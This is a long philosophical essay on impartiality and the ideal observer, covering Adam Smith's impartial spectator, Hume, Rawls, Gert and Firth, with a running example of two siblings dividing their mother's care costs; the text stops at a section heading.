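# Does impartiality make a better moral judge? The ideal observer from Adam Smith to artificial advisers

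## What an ideal observer is and what would make a judge better

In moral philosophy, an ideal observer is an imagined judge whose reactions set the standard for moral judgements. Philosophers usually give this judge knowledge of the relevant facts, impartiality, consistency and some ability to feel what a situation is like for the people in it. On an ideal observer theory, an act is right if such a judge would approve of it and wrong if the judge would disapprove. People often judge badly because they believe something false, lack information, favour themselves or contradict their earlier judgements. Philosophers choose the observer's traits to remove these flaws, as Kawall explains in *Ideal Observer Theories* (2013).

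The idea took shape in eighteenth-century Scotland. Francis Hutcheson traced moral approval to a "moral sense" that responds to kindness even when the onlooker gains nothing by it. David Hume held that someone who calls a man vicious, and not merely his enemy, has to move from his private situation to a point of view he shares with others. Adam Smith called the onlooker the impartial spectator. A century later, Henry Sidgwick wrote of the good of each person as it appears from "the point of view of the Universe". Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern statement of the theory in 1952, Richard Brandt took it up in the same decade, and in 1981 R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. Scholars still dispute whether Hume and Smith held the theory or only prepared the way for it, as Kawall notes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*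 (2006).

### One bill, several judges

Suppose Ruth and Daniel have to divide the 1,800 euros a month that their mother's care costs beyond her pension. Ruth lives around the corner from her mother and spends about fifty hours a month washing, cooking and driving for her. An agency would charge 900 euros for the same hours. Daniel lives abroad and earns twice what Ruth earns. He proposes that they each pay 900 euros. Ruth thinks he should pay the whole 1,800.

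If Daniel is the judge, he has a stake in the answer. He may honestly think that paying half each is fair, but it probably seems fairer to him because it saves him money. Their aunt would pay nothing either way, but she is terrified that the quarrel will end with her sister in a public home, so she sides with whichever of the two seems more likely to walk out. A stranger on a train has neither problem, but he knows only that two grown children share a bill of 1,800. He says 900 each because nobody has told him about Ruth's hours or the salaries.

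A second stranger knows all of this. If she counts the hours as a contribution, the siblings together bear 2,700 a month. Half of that is 1,350, and since Ruth already gives 900 in labour, Ruth pays 450 and Daniel 1,350. If the stranger also thinks that shares should follow income, Daniel owes two thirds of 2,700, which is 1,800. That is the whole bill, as Ruth asked, whereas the ill-informed stranger arrived at Daniel's figure. So an informed outsider can endorse the answer of someone with a stake, and having no stake doesn't stop a judge from missing what matters. We can't tell whether a judge was impartial from the verdict alone, because impartiality depends on how the judge reached it.

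The aunt is disinterested, since she has no personal stake in who pays, but she isn't dispassionate, because fear drives her judgement. (Her love for her sister is arguably a kind of stake, so the distinction is not always sharp.) Daniel could be the reverse, working out his offer calmly at a spreadsheet while having a clear stake in the result. Even the informed stranger, who knows the number "fifty hours", may still be unable to imagine lifting her own mother out of a bath.

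John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) contains requirements for all of these judges. Rawls wanted to identify people whose moral judgements deserve some initial trust. The judge must be safe from punishment for the decision and must not stand to gain by it. He must look into the facts and hear every side. He must also imagine all the competing interests and give each the care he would give it if it were his own. Normal intelligence is enough. Rawls picked these traits because, in our experience, they help people to find things out. He refused to define a competent judge by the verdicts the judge gives or the principles he accepts, because then competent judges' support for a principle would be no evidence for it.

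Adding "wise" to the ideal observer's qualities creates the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) explains that the observer is then ideal because she always judges properly, while judging properly means judging as she does. People who are not wise also learn little from being told that a wise person would know the answer.

### Impartial in what respect, and towards whom

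Calling someone impartial is incomplete without saying toward whom and in what respect. In *Impartiality*, Bernard Gert (2005) defines a person A as impartial in respect R with regard to group G if and only if A's conduct in that respect does not depend at all on which members of G gain or lose by it. For example, a teacher may be impartial toward her students in grading their exams but not in calling on them in class, where she picks the boys more often.

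Gert uses the definition to reject most philosophers' assumption that impartiality means treating like cases alike. His example is a disgruntled baseball umpire who widens and narrows the strike zone every few innings, without regard to which team benefits. The umpire is inconsistent and bad at his job, but he is impartial between the teams. Impartiality in this sense isn't always good. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a father who has promised an heirloom to one of his two sons, but then tosses a coin to decide which of them will get it. The toss is perfectly impartial, but his promise makes it the wrong way to decide.

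The choice of group matters as much. A judge might be impartial between Ruth and Daniel and settle their quarrel by moving the mother to a cheaper home. The definition allows this because the mother is not in the group. Gert adds that the group cannot be chosen impartially, because a person can only be impartial towards a group that has already been chosen. He thinks this helps to explain why disputes about abortion and animals are so hard to resolve.

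Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, finds the analysis too strict because some rules require attention to who benefits. A manager who rewards workers by what they produce has to look at who produced what, and surely she can do that impartially. Hooker proposes instead that someone applies a rule impartially when she is guided only by the distinctions the rule makes relevant. A judge who divides the care bill by income must look at Daniel's salary and ignore how much she likes him. This seems merely to move the question of partiality to the choice of rule, though, and Hooker acknowledges that a person can apply a rule with complete fairness after choosing it for selfish reasons. Daniel may follow "equal shares in cash" to the last cent, having chosen that rule because it is cheap for him.

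None of this implies that everyone's interests count equally. That is a separate moral view, on which a benefit of a given size matters equally whoever receives it. Applied directly to the siblings' problem, it would favour giving the 1,800 euros a month to people in extreme poverty, where the money would almost certainly do more good. An impartial judge might accept that conclusion, or she might just as well conclude that all children owe more to their own mothers than to strangers. Kawall, following the philosopher Cynthia Stark, points out that an impartial and all-knowing observer could well approve of people who favour those they love.

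A racist can be impartial in a weak sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers a man who believes that the well-being of one race matters less than that of others, and who thinks this is so objectively true that everyone ought to agree, including the people it harms. He makes no exception for himself. On a loose reading, he meets the demand that moral judgements hold from every point of view. A stricter reading would require that he still endorse the judgement if he stood in each of the other positions. Hardly any racist would meet that requirement, but hardly any moral judgement of any kind would meet it either.

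### Three uses, and a question behind them

Philosophers have put the observer to three different uses, and an objection to one may leave the others untouched.

Firth used the ideal observer to explain what moral words mean. On his account, when Ruth says that half each is unfair, her sentence means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react against it. An obvious difficulty, which Taliaferro (2005) notes in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, is that a person can make a moral judgement without any interest in how a hypothetical being would respond. Ruth, for example, is thinking about her brother.

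The observer can instead be the standard for whether a moral judgment is correct. Ruth may mean whatever people ordinarily mean by "unfair", and the observer's reaction determines whether she is right. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, attributes this use to Brandt and adopts it in reconstructing Smith.

The third use is practical. People ask what they would think if they knew more, had calmed down and had nothing to gain, and then try to get closer to that condition. Brandt's lecture *Moral Philosophy and the Analysis of Language* (1963) argues for something like this. Brandt thought moral philosophy should work out what people would prefer if they were in a normal frame of mind, had all the available relevant knowledge vividly in mind and made no mistakes in logic, and that it should teach them how to find this out for themselves. It need not begin with the meaning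 of ordinary moral words. In Brandt's view, someone who prefers a smaller pleasure today to a larger one next week, purely because today is nearer, has failed to picture next week properly.

Critics often object that no human can take the standpoint of an all-knowing observer. This is a problem for using the observer as a practical guide, but Kawall replies that a theory of what makes acts right is not a set of instructions for making decisions. We can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation, and we might likewise predict the observer's reactions indirectly, by collecting facts and letting other people point out our prejudices.

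The underlying question is whether the observer detects what is right or makes it right. Moral realists, as Sayre-McCord defines them in *Realism, Moral* (2013), hold that moral judgements purport to report facts and that there are such facts. For a realist, the observer can at most be superb at detecting them. On the other view, her approval constitutes the rightness of an act, much as the last bid at an auction constitutes the price. Kawall reserves the name "ideal observer theory" for this second view. It allows moral judgements to be correct or mistaken without there being moral facts independent of everyone's reactions. Ben-Moshe finds it appealing for that reason, though he doesn't claim to have ruled realism out.

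The two views differ over whether the observer can be wrong. If she only detects what is right, it makes sense to say that she got something wrong, however good she is, and Taliaferro reports that critics raise this point against ideal observers. If her reaction makes the act right, she cannot be wrong, but what is right then depends entirely on which qualities she is defined as having. Adding or removing compassion may change which acts are right, so a defender of this view needs to explain why she should have these qualities rather than a slightly different set.

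### What "a better judge" could mean

Someone who claims that impartiality makes people better judges could have any of four things in mind.

The claim may be that irrelevant facts have less influence on the verdict. This is fairly easy to check with a swap test, which swaps the parties and keeps the relevant facts the same. If the tester tells the judge that Daniel does the fifty hours and Ruth has the salary abroad, the 450 and the 1,350 should swap too. But the tester must first decide which facts are relevant, which is partly a moral decision.

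A judge may also be better in the sense of being more consistent with her own principles. To test this, one can ask her for a principle first, then present a series of cases and count how often her verdicts depart from it. Gert's umpire would do well on a test that swaps the two teams but badly on this one. A departure shows only that the verdict and the principle conflict, not which of them the judge should give up.

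A third sense is agreement with other careful judges, which can be tested by giving the same case to several people who have not conferred. Rawls made such agreement a condition of trust. If a third of the competent judges decided one way, a third the other way, and the rest could not decide, he saw no ground for confidence in any of them. Gert argues that informed and impartial people may disagree because they rank death, pain and disability differently. If impartiality guaranteed unanimity, every split decision of the United States Supreme Court would show that some justice was biased, ignorant or confused. Agreement can also mislead. Ben-Moshe observes that a judge in a slaveholding society might sincerely weigh the interests of "all concerned" but include only the other slaveholders.

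Most people presumably want the fourth thing from a better judge, verdicts that are true by some standard independent of the judges. An optician can check a patient's reading against the printed chart, but ethics has no agreed chart. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* puts it, we do not seem to perceive moral truth as we perceive a screen in front of us. Kawall would answer that this asks for certainty, which few philosophers now require for knowledge of any kind. We can be confident that an ideal observer would recoil from torture, and we can reason outwards from there. That seems right, but a good record on torture is weak evidence of good judgment about care bills, which are what people bring to a judge.

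Judges can therefore achieve the first three kinds of improvement in full while the fourth remains in doubt. Suppose everyone in a town believes that unpaid care within a family is not a cost, whoever gives it. Ten careful townspeople hear the case separately, and all of them say 900 each. They give the same answer when the siblings are swapped, because they would disregard Daniel's hours as readily as Ruth's. They follow their principle consistently and agree completely, but that doesn't settle whether the hours ought to count. A realist will want to know whether the townspeople have missed a moral fact, and someone who thinks that the observer's reactions constitute fairness will want to know whether a judge who could vividly imagine those fifty hours would dismiss them.

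Failures are more informative. If a judge counts the hours when Ruth works them but ignores them when Daniel does, and nothing else relevant has changed, at least one of the two verdicts is mistaken. We can know this without a theory of what share is fair.

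## Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith published *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1759 and was still revising it in 1790, the year he died. He wanted to explain how people actually come to judge one another and themselves. He starts with ordinary onlookers and introduces the impartial spectator after people have found out how unreliable those onlookers are.

### Changing places

In the book's opening section, *Of the Sense of Propriety*, Smith argues that if your brother is on the rack, you cannot sense what he suffers, because your senses do not reach beyond your own body. You can only imagine what you would feel in his place, which gives you a weaker version of the feeling. Smith calls this "changing places in fancy". As evidence, he notes that people pull back their own leg when they see a blow about to land on someone else's, and that a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope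 twists and sways as he does. Smith calls the resulting fellow-feeling "sympathy", and he applies the word to any passion, including joy and resentment.

Sympathy comes more from the other person's situation than from the sight of his emotion. If a stranger is shouting with rage, we don't usually become angry along with him. We don't know what provoked him, but we can see the people he is threatening, so we side with them. We can also feel for someone what he doesn't feel himself. We blush for a rude man who isn't embarrassed, and we pity a man who has lost his reason and sits there singing. AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020) contrasts this with Hume's account, on which we catch feelings from one another. That account doesn't explain why we blush for the rude man, since he has no embarrassment for us to catch.

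Judgement begins when the onlooker compares feelings. Suppose Ruth is in tears after a bad night at her mother's flat. A friend imagines the night and feels some of the exhaustion and dismay herself. She notices that her feelings match Ruth's, and noticing this is approval, in that Ruth's distress now seems to her a fitting response. If Ruth were crying as hard over a missed train, the friend would imagine missing a train, feel a little annoyed, and notice the gap between their feelings, which is disapproval. Smith thinks we judge opinions in the same way, since I can't be convinced by your arguments and still disapprove of your conclusion.

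The friend has to feel this after imagining the night. As Sayre-McCord points out in *Sentiments and Spectators*, it isn't enough for her to believe that she would feel it if she were Ruth. A man may know that he would be wildly jealous in his neighbour's marriage, and may find the neighbour's jealousy understandable, but if he feels no jealousy as he imagines the case, he doesn't approve of it. So Smith can distinguish understanding someone from agreeing with him, though Sayre-McCord admits that it is puzzling what counts as successfully imagining oneself in another person's place.

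Herold (2014), in *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation*, distinguishes imagining your situation with my likes and dislikes from imagining it with yours. Smith's opening pages contain phrases that suit both. He writes that we conceive what "we ourselves" should feel, but also that we become "in some measure the same person" as the sufferer. If Ruth's friend is a nurse who finds it easy to bathe a patient, the friend's verdict on Ruth's tears may depend on whether she imagines Ruth's situation with her own likes and dislikes or with Ruth's.

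Hume raised a different problem. He and Smith agreed that approving of something is always pleasant, but sharing another person's grief hurts. If sympathy is approval, as Smith had first said, then sharing grief should be pleasant too. In a note added to the second edition, Smith replied by separating two feelings. The feeling we share may be as unpleasant as the original, but noticing that we share it always produces a second, pleasant feeling, and only this second feeling is approval. Ruth's friend, for example, is upset by the night she imagines but takes some comfort in seeing it as Ruth does. The reply removes the contradiction, but it assumes that people always enjoy finding that they feel alike. That seems doubtful for a man who discovers that he shares the spite of someone he despises.

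### Propriety and merit

For Smith, a feeling has propriety when it suits what caused it. An onlooker judges propriety by imagining that she is the agent. The good or harm that the feeling aims at or tends to produce gives it merit or demerit, which is what makes an action deserve reward or punishment. To judge merit, the onlooker imagines being one of the people affected and sees whether she feels gratitude or resentment in their place.

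A judgement of merit also depends on a judgement of propriety. Suppose Ruth resents Daniel for offering only 900 euros. An onlooker who imagines being Ruth may resent him at once, but the onlooker also has to imagine being Daniel. If she learns that he is paying for his daughter's medical treatment, she might find that she would make the same offer. Her resentment on Ruth's behalf then fades, although Ruth is no better off. If she learns instead that Daniel is counting on Ruth to give in, her resentment stays. Smith's rule in Part II is that an action, however harmful, is not a proper object of resentment if nothing was improper in the motives behind it. He is less strict about gratitude. Sayre-McCord notes that, for Smith, we can sympathise with someone's gratitude for an improper act, but only a little.

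Onlookers feel less than the person they are watching, so their feelings usually match only if that person calms down. Smith therefore places propriety at the "pitch which the spectator can go along with". Most people's grief and anger over private injuries are above that pitch. When these feelings are below it, which can also happen, we call the person insensible or spiritless.

The impartial spectator allows people to feel more for their own families than for others. The Stoics taught that we should regard our own losses as we regard a neighbour's. In Part III, chapter 3, Smith answers that a man who felt no more for the death of his own father or son than for the death of anyone else's would seem neither a good son nor a good father. He adds that we easily pardon a parent who loves too much but detest one who feels nothing. On these matters, he thinks Racine and Richardson are better teachers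 than the Stoics.

### From real onlookers to an imagined one

In the first chapter of Part III, Smith imagines a human being who grows up entirely alone. With no mirror, this person could no more think about the beauty or ugliness of his character than of his face. Other people would provide the mirror, because their expressions would show him whether they shared his feelings. We begin by judging others, discover that they are judging us, and start looking at our own conduct as they would. Smith describes himself as dividing into two people when he examines his own conduct, one who judges and one who is judged.

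Conscience involves more than worrying about what other people think, because other people disagree. Ruth's husband thinks she spends too much time on her mother, while the aunt thinks she spends too little. On Sayre-McCord's reconstruction, Ruth has to work out whose approval is worth having. She discounts people who misunderstand what she did or why, and people whose own stake influences their reaction. That leaves an informed onlooker with no stake in the matter, and if there is no such person around, she has to imagine one.

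People also want to deserve the approval they get. In the second chapter Smith distinguishes the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, and he thinks the second is not merely a by-product of the first. A man who praises us for something we did not do "applauds not us, but another person", and the compliment ought to embarrass us. Someone who has acted well in secret can still enjoy the thought of what people would say if they knew. Smith's best example is a man who bribes every judge in his lawsuit. The unanimous verdict wins him the suit, but it can't assure him that he was in the right. If he had gone to court only to find that out, he would never have bribed the judges, but he also had a separate desire to win.

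We give more weight to other people's opinions when we are less sure of our own. Smith compares poets with mathematicians. Racine gave up writing for the stage after one of his plays did badly, while the two greatest mathematicians Smith had known seemed untroubled when the public ignored their work, because they could prove their results. Moral judgement is surely closer to poetry, so people can hardly do without real onlookers, even after they have learned to imagine a better one.

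Smith describes the imagined spectator as a court of appeal. The "man without", the actual public, judges first, and the "man within" can overturn the verdict. But when everyone around us condemns us loudly, Smith says, the man within acquits us only "with fear and hesitation". His example of unjust blame is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse had broken on the wheel for the supposed murder of his son. Even at the end, Calas seemed to suffer more from the disgrace than from the cruelty. Smith thinks the only real comfort for people in that position is to appeal to a still higher judge, God, who sees everything.

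### The lost finger and the earthquake

A huge landscape of woods and mountains, seen through the window where Smith is writing, looks smaller than the room he sits in. To compare them properly, he has to imagine standing about equally far from both. He thinks interests work the same way. A small gain of my own looks larger to me than a stranger's ruin. To compare the two, I must look at them from the place of a third person who has no particular connection with either of us.

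Smith then supposes that an earthquake swallows up all of China. A humane man in Europe hears the news, expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, perhaps speculates about the effects on trade, and then goes back to his business or pleasure. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he will snore soundly "over the ruin of a hundred millions of his brethren". Smith asks whether this man would let all those people die to save his finger, and answers that the world has never produced a villain capable of it.

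That answer is too confident, and Smith offers little for it beyond the horror he expects readers to feel. But his argument requires only that most people who would lose sleep over the finger would also refuse the trade, which seems right. If people acted on their strongest feeling, they would accept. Smith concludes that the "feeble spark of benevolence" can't be what restrains them, and he credits "reason, principle, conscience" instead. This still fits his theory about changing places, though it may sound different, because the man grasps how he would look to a spectator, as one person in a multitude who would deserve everyone's resentment if he put his finger first.

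Shortly after describing each person as one of a multitude, Smith writes that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the theft would help the poor man far more than it would hurt the rich man. So he doesn't take being one of a multitude to mean that the act with the largest total benefit is always right. John Rawls nonetheless helped spread the view that Smith's spectator supports utilitarianism.

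The spectator also does not ask us to grieve for everyone. Smith mocks the "whining and melancholy moralists" who think that happy people should feel guilty while anyone anywhere is suffering. He sees no point in being anxious about people "whom we can neither serve nor hurt". That phrase fairly described earthquake victims in China from the position of an eighteenth-century European, but not from that of someone who can send them money the same afternoon. By Smith's own reasoning, the spectator asks more of the person who can help, since Smith thinks impartiality matters most where our conduct affects other people.

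### Hume's general point of view

Hume had also noticed that sympathy weakens with distance. Sympathy alone would make a kind neighbour seem more virtuous than an equally kind stranger abroad. Hume's remedy is to judge from what he calls the general point of view. In the passage that Herold quotes, Hume holds that when we evaluate someone's character we "over-look our own interest" and ignore whether the people it affects are acquaintances or strangers, countrymen or foreigners.

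Smith's third person makes much the same correction, but he must also imagine himself in the agent's position and see whether the motive fits the situation. Hume's judge sympathises mainly with the people affected by someone's character, and approves of traits that are useful or agreeable to them or to their owner. Smith accepts that the qualities we approve of are generally useful, but he denies that we approve of them mainly for that reason. He writes in Part I that we admire another man's good judgement because it is accurate, and that its usefulness is "plainly an after-thought". Suppose Ruth cares for her mother chiefly to make Daniel look bad. Her mother gets the same fifty hours, but Hume's judge can still dislike the spite because of the damage that such a trait usually does. Smith's judge can disapprove without considering that damage, because he imagines being Ruth and finds that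 he can't share her motive.

### Self-deceit and general rules

Both corrections depend on the honesty of the person making them, and in the fourth chapter of Part III Smith doubts that people are honest when it matters most. AdamSmithWorks' *Conscience and Moral Rules in Adam Smith* describes a more cautious tone from this chapter on. Smith argues that when we are about to act, we are too eager to judge clearly. We may briefly see how the matter looks to somebody else, but even then not quite accurately. Afterwards we are calm enough to judge, but by then the judgement can do little except make us sorry. Thinking badly of ourselves is so unpleasant that we often ignore the evidence, and some people deliberately revive an old hatred so that what they did will go on seeming justified.

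Smith argues against Francis Hutcheson's idea of a moral sense on the grounds that we judge ourselves less accurately than we judge other people. If we had a special faculty for perceiving moral qualities, he argues, it should perceive our own motives best, because they are closest to it. This is a good argument against a faculty that simply registers whatever is in front of it. But a defender of the moral sense could reply that self-love distorts this sense, just as Smith says it distorts the judgement of the man within.

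Smith's remedy is general rules. We see other people do things that disgust us, hear everyone around us express the same disgust, and resolve never to do such things ourselves. Smith insists that the particular reactions come first. Someone who watches a man murder a friend who trusted him doesn't need a rule to be horrified, and the rule against murder grows out of many such reactions. The rule then helps people most when their own judgement is at its worst. Smith imagines a man so furious that his enemy's death seems small compensation for a slight. If he had never considered revenge before, he would be sure that every impartial spectator would approve. He holds back because of a rule he adopted earlier, when he was judging other people and had nothing at stake.

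For Daniel, such a rule might be that whoever does the work should get credit for it. He may well believe this firmly about his colleagues, which would make it awkward to drop the rule when the bill for his mother's care arrives.

But general rules can only be as good as the reactions behind them. Smith says that hearing others share our disgust "satisfies us that we view them in the proper light", but these others are the same neighbours whose ignorance and interests made an imagined spectator necessary. In the town where unpaid care doesn't count as a cost, nobody is disgusted when a brother ignores it, so no rule will form. Rules protect a person from making exceptions for himself much more than from a mistake he shares with everyone he knows. Smith sees a version of this danger in war and in factional quarrels, where the partial spectator is close by and the impartial one is far away,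 so a man can win his fellow citizens' applause by cheating foreigners. Amartya Sen has since emphasised Smith's distant spectators.

### When luck changes the verdict

If two friends drive home equally drunk and only one of them kills a cyclist, almost everyone blames that driver more, although both made the same choice and only luck separated them. Smith devotes a section of Part II to this influence of fortune and calls it an "irregularity of sentiments". We are more grateful to someone who has helped us than to someone who tried just as hard and failed, and we punish murder more severely than attempted murder. Smith grants that everybody accepts, in the abstract, that people should be judged by their intentions and not by accidents, but we do otherwise in particular cases.

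Sayre-McCord stresses that the impartial spectator does so as well. He has other irregularities. He sympathises more easily with disappointments of the imagination than with bodily pain, so losing a mistress makes a better tragedy than losing a leg, even though losing a leg is the greater misfortune. Fashion, custom and rank influence him, although Smith thinks he resists them in some cases.

A swap test would not detect the influence of luck. If the drivers change places, the spectator still puts the heavier blame on whichever one hit the cyclist. He is impartial between them, and if he is making a mistake, it is about whether the outcome should count.

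Smith defends the irregularity as useful. If good intentions earned full credit, people would have less reason to make sure they succeed. If bad intentions alone earned full punishment, the authorities would be tempted to pry into everyone's thoughts. This is an odd defence, because Smith denies that usefulness is the basic standard of right and wrong, yet he seems to rely on it to rescue his own standard.

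Sayre-McCord argues that Smith is consistent. We can examine our moral standard only by using the standards we already hold. Because the impartial spectator cares about usefulness, provided nobody gains it improperly, we can cite usefulness in the spectator's defence without treating it as the foundation of morality. Sayre-McCord finds the basis for this in Smith's dispute with Hutcheson, who thought it as absurd to call the moral sense good or evil as to call the sense of taste sweet or bitter. Smith replies that if we saw a man cheering as a tyrant had an innocent person executed, we would call the man's moral feelings depraved. So people can judge moral standards morally. If a standard fails its own test, we have reason to change it. But Sayre-McCord does not think that passing proves a standard correct, since some other standard might approve of itself and still be defective.

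This answers the charge of contradiction, but AdamSmithWorks credits Sayre-McCord himself with raising a difficulty. Suppose the impartial spectator reviews his own approvals. To approve is to notice that one shares a feeling, and he can't fail to share his own, so his approvals pass automatically. If a different spectator reviews them, that spectator may well object, but then it is unclear why he shouldn't have set the standard in the first place.

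There may be a way out, because a spectator can judge blame and punishment as he judges any other conduct, by entering into the motives of those who punish and the resentment of those they punish. He might imagine being the second driver, in prison for years while his friend is at home, and find his resentment hard to dismiss. He might also imagine being the cyclist's widow and find that a small fine would insult her. The result of this review isn't settled in advance, and it may not support Smith. Good incentives give a state a reason to punish the unlucky driver more heavily, but they don't show that he deserves more blame than his friend, which is what merit was supposed to be about.

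It is unclear from Smith's writing whether he thought luck should count in moral judgment. Sayre-McCord believes Smith accepted the spectator's verdicts about luck as correct rather than as useful illusions. Yet Smith also writes that we all acknowledge the maxim about intentions "ought entirely to regulate" our feelings, and Sayre-McCord concedes the passage is ambiguous. On balance, Smith can hold both views without contradicting himself, but he hasn't shown that luck should count.

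### Did Smith hold an ideal observer theory?

Sayre-McCord gives Roderick Firth much of the credit for the idea that Smith's spectator is an ideal observer. The text gives this reading some support. Smith speaks of "the ideal man within the breast", and he writes that we would have to reform if we saw ourselves as others would see us "if they knew all". He also needs some standard of correct judgement, even though he says he is investigating a matter of fact, namely how creatures as "weak and imperfect" as we are come to judge. As Sayre-McCord observes, we can't explain how people judge that something is circular without some account of what it is to be circular. In the same way, a theory of how people judge actions to be proper has to include an account of what makes such a judgement accurate.

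Two well-known books on Smith lean the other way. T. D. Campbell's *Adam Smith's Science of Morals* (1971) treats the spectator as part of a science of how societies acquire their morals, and takes him to represent the normal reactions of an ordinary bystander. D. D. Raphael, in *The Impartial Spectator* (2007), sees Smith as explaining how conscience develops. Sayre-McCord thinks the spectator does set a standard but is much less than an ideal observer. He must understand the agent's situation, feelings and intentions and have no personal stake, but Smith never requires him to know an action's long-term effects or to care equally about everyone it might affect. Luck and fashion can also sway his judgments, which is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of an ideal observer.

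The appeal to God in Part III also suggests that the impartial spectator is neither all-knowing nor unshakeable. Smith places God, who knows everything and whom nobody can mislead, above the spectator as a last resort for people, such as Calas, whose own conscience has begun to waver.

AdamSmithWorks proposes a middle position, close to Ben-Moshe's, and calls it a modest ideal observer theory. The spectator sets the standard because he is well informed and unbiased, and an actual community that lacks these qualities can be wrong. But people build him out of their own experience of judging and being judged, so they could acquire his qualities. This position fits Smith's text better than either of its rivals because it accounts for his claim that the man within can overrule the public, and doesn't credit the spectator with powers that Smith never gave him.

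The modest reading also has the same weakness as general rules. If people construct the spectator from the reactions of those around them, he may miss what they miss. AdamSmithWorks replies that people who keep imagining themselves in other positions get better at it, and so come to see more than any single neighbour. That is plausible for positions they have some reason to imagine. If nobody in the town has ever thought of Ruth's fifty hours as a burden, it isn't clear what would prompt anyone to start.

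## Firth's ideal observer and the dispute over whether such observers agree

People who build an impartial spectator out of their own experience may give him their own blind spots. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth instead imagined an observer who knows every fact from the start. Firth accepted that any plausible description of this observer would be "a partial description of God".

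On Firth's analysis, to say that an act is wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The reaction must be something a psychologist could describe without moral words, such as a feeling of disapproval. If the reaction were the belief that the act is wrong, Firth would be using "wrong" to explain "wrong". Because the analysis refers to any ideal observer, one observer's disapproval is not enough if another would not disapprove.

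Firth called his analysis dispositional, objectivist and absolutist. It is dispositional because it concerns how an ideal observer would react, even if none ever exists, just as "this sugar is soluble" concerns what the sugar would do in water, even if it never gets wet. This also let Firth call the analysis objectivist, because he reserved "subjectivist" for analyses on which every moral statement would be false by definition in a universe without minds. On his own analysis, cruelty could still be wrong in that universe, since it could still be true that an ideal observer would recoil from it. Many philosophers use "subjectivist" more widely, for any view that makes right and wrong depend on somebody's reactions, and would apply it to Firth too.

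"Absolutist" means "not relativistic", as Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018) explains. An analysis is relativistic in Firth's sense if it can't do without words such as "I" or "now", which refer to different things depending on who speaks and when. Suppose "unfair" meant "I would disapprove of this if I knew all the facts and had no stake". When Ruth called half each unfair and Daniel denied it, she would be talking about her reactions and he about his. Both could be right, just as they could if Ruth said "I'm hungry" and Daniel said "I'm not". Firth's analysis contains no "I", so on his account Ruth and Daniel do contradict each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on the ground that it explains how people can really disagree, which theories that tie moral truth to somebody's state of mind often struggle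 to do.

### Six qualities and the errors they remove

Firth derived the observer's qualities by idealising what people already expect of a careful moral judge. We dismiss an opinion when the speaker didn't know something, couldn't imagine it or favoured one side, so Firth described an observer entirely free of these faults. He had to describe each quality without moral words, because calling the observer "fair" or "wise" would have made his definition circular. Some philosophers have since used his list of qualities as a specification for software.

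Firth's observer is omniscient about non-moral facts, so it has no ignorance or false beliefs about them. Firth leaves moral facts out because it would be useless to explain a right act as one approved by someone who already knows what is right.

If we required the observer to know only the relevant facts, we would have to settle a moral question before consulting him, because "relevant" here means morally relevant. We would have to decide, for example, that the stranger on the train needed to hear about Ruth's fifty hours but not about the colour of the agency's vans. In 1955 Brandt suggested avoiding this problem by counting a fact as relevant if not knowing it could change the observer's reaction. Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, reports Firth's answer that we would then need a second observer, who knows everything, to tell us what the first one has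 to know. A judge with gaps in his knowledge may also be wrong about how much the facts he does know matter.

Omnipercipience removes failures of imagination. The informed stranger knew about Ruth's fifty hours but perhaps couldn't imagine them. A judge who has all the facts right may also weigh them wrongly because she pictures this week's quarrel vividly and next year's exhaustion only dimly. Firth's observer imagines everything at once and with full vividness. Vividness is psychological, so Firth needs no moral term to describe it.

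Firth defines disinterestedness using properties that can't be defined without a proper name or a word like "I", such as being Ruth's mother. Being a widow doesn't count, because it can be defined without either. As Jaśtal sets out the definition, a person has a particular interest in something if she wants it, believes that it has such a property, and would want it less, or not at all, without that belief. Firth's observer has no particular interests, which is a stricter requirement than having no money at stake. The aunt wants to keep a woman out of a public home because that woman is her sister, so she isn't disinterested by Firth's definition. But the observer can still approve of people who look after their own mothers, since "the agent's own mother" contains no name.

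Firth's observer is "dispassionate" only in the sense that he can't feel jealousy, self-love, personal hatred or any other emotion directed at particular individuals as such. He can still be appalled by cruelty, whoever the victim is. He needs feelings of some kind, because without them he would have no reactions for the analysis to use. So Firth's definition doesn't depend on whether calm people judge better, which is a question for psychologists.

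The consistency requirement removes the influence of mood. An ideal observer who considered the same act again would react to it in the same way. Gert's umpire, whose strike zone shifts, fails this requirement. Firth could not require more consistency than this, such as treating morally similar cases alike, without first deciding which similarities matter morally.

In all other respects the observer is a normal human being. This last quality is the vaguest of the six, but Firth needs it to explain the observer's reactions. Knowing everything about a burn doesn't make anyone mind it, so Firth bases those reactions on ordinary human psychology. Kawall (2012), in *Meaningful Lives, Ideal Observers, and Views from Nowhere*, complains that philosophers who ask whether our lives matter from "the viewpoint of the universe" fail to say what character a being with that viewpoint would have. Firth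 does say, though only by referring to normal human beings. On Jaśtal's reading, "normal" seems to mean the average person whom we would hold responsible for what he does, whatever his culture or period, which assumes that such a person exists.

Critics charge that impartiality is itself a moral ideal, so Firth has put morality into the observer after all. In *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, Taliaferro points out that other critics deny that impartiality is morally desirable, so it is not an obvious moral ideal. Jaśtal takes a sharper version of the charge from the British philosopher Jonathan Harrison, who asked why the observer should react alike to two cases that differ only in who is involved. On Firth's theory, only the observer's reactions can answer this moral question, but Firth has already answered it by defining the observer as impartial. I see no way around this objection,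 although it troubles only those who think that a person's identity alone might matter morally.

### Why love and compassion are missing

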